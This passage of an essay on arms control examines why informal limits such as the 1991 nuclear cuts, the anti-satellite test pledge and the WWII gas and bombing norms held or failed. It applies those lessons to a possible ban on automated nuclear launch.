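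The cuts suited many of the people who had to make them. The US Navy already wanted to get rid of some of its nuclear missiles, and Bush's national security adviser privately called a planned air force missile "a terrible program". A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save 11 billion roubles. Moscow also considered scrapping its nuclear bombers, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, rejected the idea. American officials have since complained that Russia never fully carried out its part, which is hard to verify without inspections.

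By 1991, unlike in 1985, the United States and the Soviet Union had largely finished modernising their forces. Bidgood and Revill think states are more likely to copy each other's promises at such times, and expect fewer to copy nuclear promises now that most nuclear-armed states are building weapons again. AI is also changing much faster than missiles did, so governments may be reluctant to rule out uses they have not yet explored.

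The anti-satellite pledge is narrower, covering only tests in which a missile launched from Earth destroys a satellite, which can scatter debris that endangers everyone's spacecraft. The UN General Assembly endorsed it in 2022, and 54 companies in 17 countries later signed a statement of support. Russia and China reacted badly. Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, only the United States has made the pledge, and it had already shown in 2008 that its missiles could destroy a satellite. Many of the other countries that made the pledge had nothing to give up, as Downs and his colleagues would have expected.

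### What makes a limit last

Some unwritten limits have failed within months. In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the warring countries not to bomb civilians, and Britain and Germany both agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw that same month, though Britain and Germany mostly spared each other's cities for almost a year. In August 1940 German aircraft hit central London, apparently by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin the next night. By 1942 British crews had orders to attack German residential areas. *How Durable Is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* compares the nuclear taboo with the norm against bombing cities and concludes that the taboo is much more fragile than most analysts understand.

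The rule on bombing was hard to obey, because factories stood among houses and bombers often missed by miles. Commanders also expected bombing to help win the war. Yet the same countries did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield. Schelling, the theorist of nuclear threats, suggested that both sides could recognise "no gas" as a rule without discussing it, while any rule that allowed some gas would have raised questions about how much and where.

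A clear line and a small gain from crossing it therefore both seem to help. The other cases suggest two more conditions, that outsiders can see a breach and that the armed forces themselves support the limit:

| Condition | Non-use of nuclear weapons | No destructive anti-satellite tests | No automated launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Yes | Yes | Only if the rule says who must decide, and when |
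| Little gain from breaking it | Usually | Yes, for states with other ways to disable satellites | Yes for states with secure forces, not for frightened ones |
| Visible breaches | Yes | Yes | No, unless the owner announces the system |
| Support inside the military | Mixed | Probably, where forces depend on satellites | Strong in the United States, mostly unknown elsewhere |

Governments could make a limit on automated nuclear launch clearer by keeping it narrow, like the anti-satellite pledge. A rule that no machine may send a launch order is easier to recognise than a promise of "meaningful" control, but it would not cover the software that advises the president.

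Visibility is much harder to improve. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument can take a comparable reading from launch software.

Support for the limit inside the military may partly make up for this. Officers have a reason to oppose automated launch because it would take decisions away from them. They would also see a breach that foreigners could not, and they could refuse to go along with it, as Akhromeyev did, or tell someone. Either would take far more courage in a country where generals who object to the leader's plans lose their posts or their lives.
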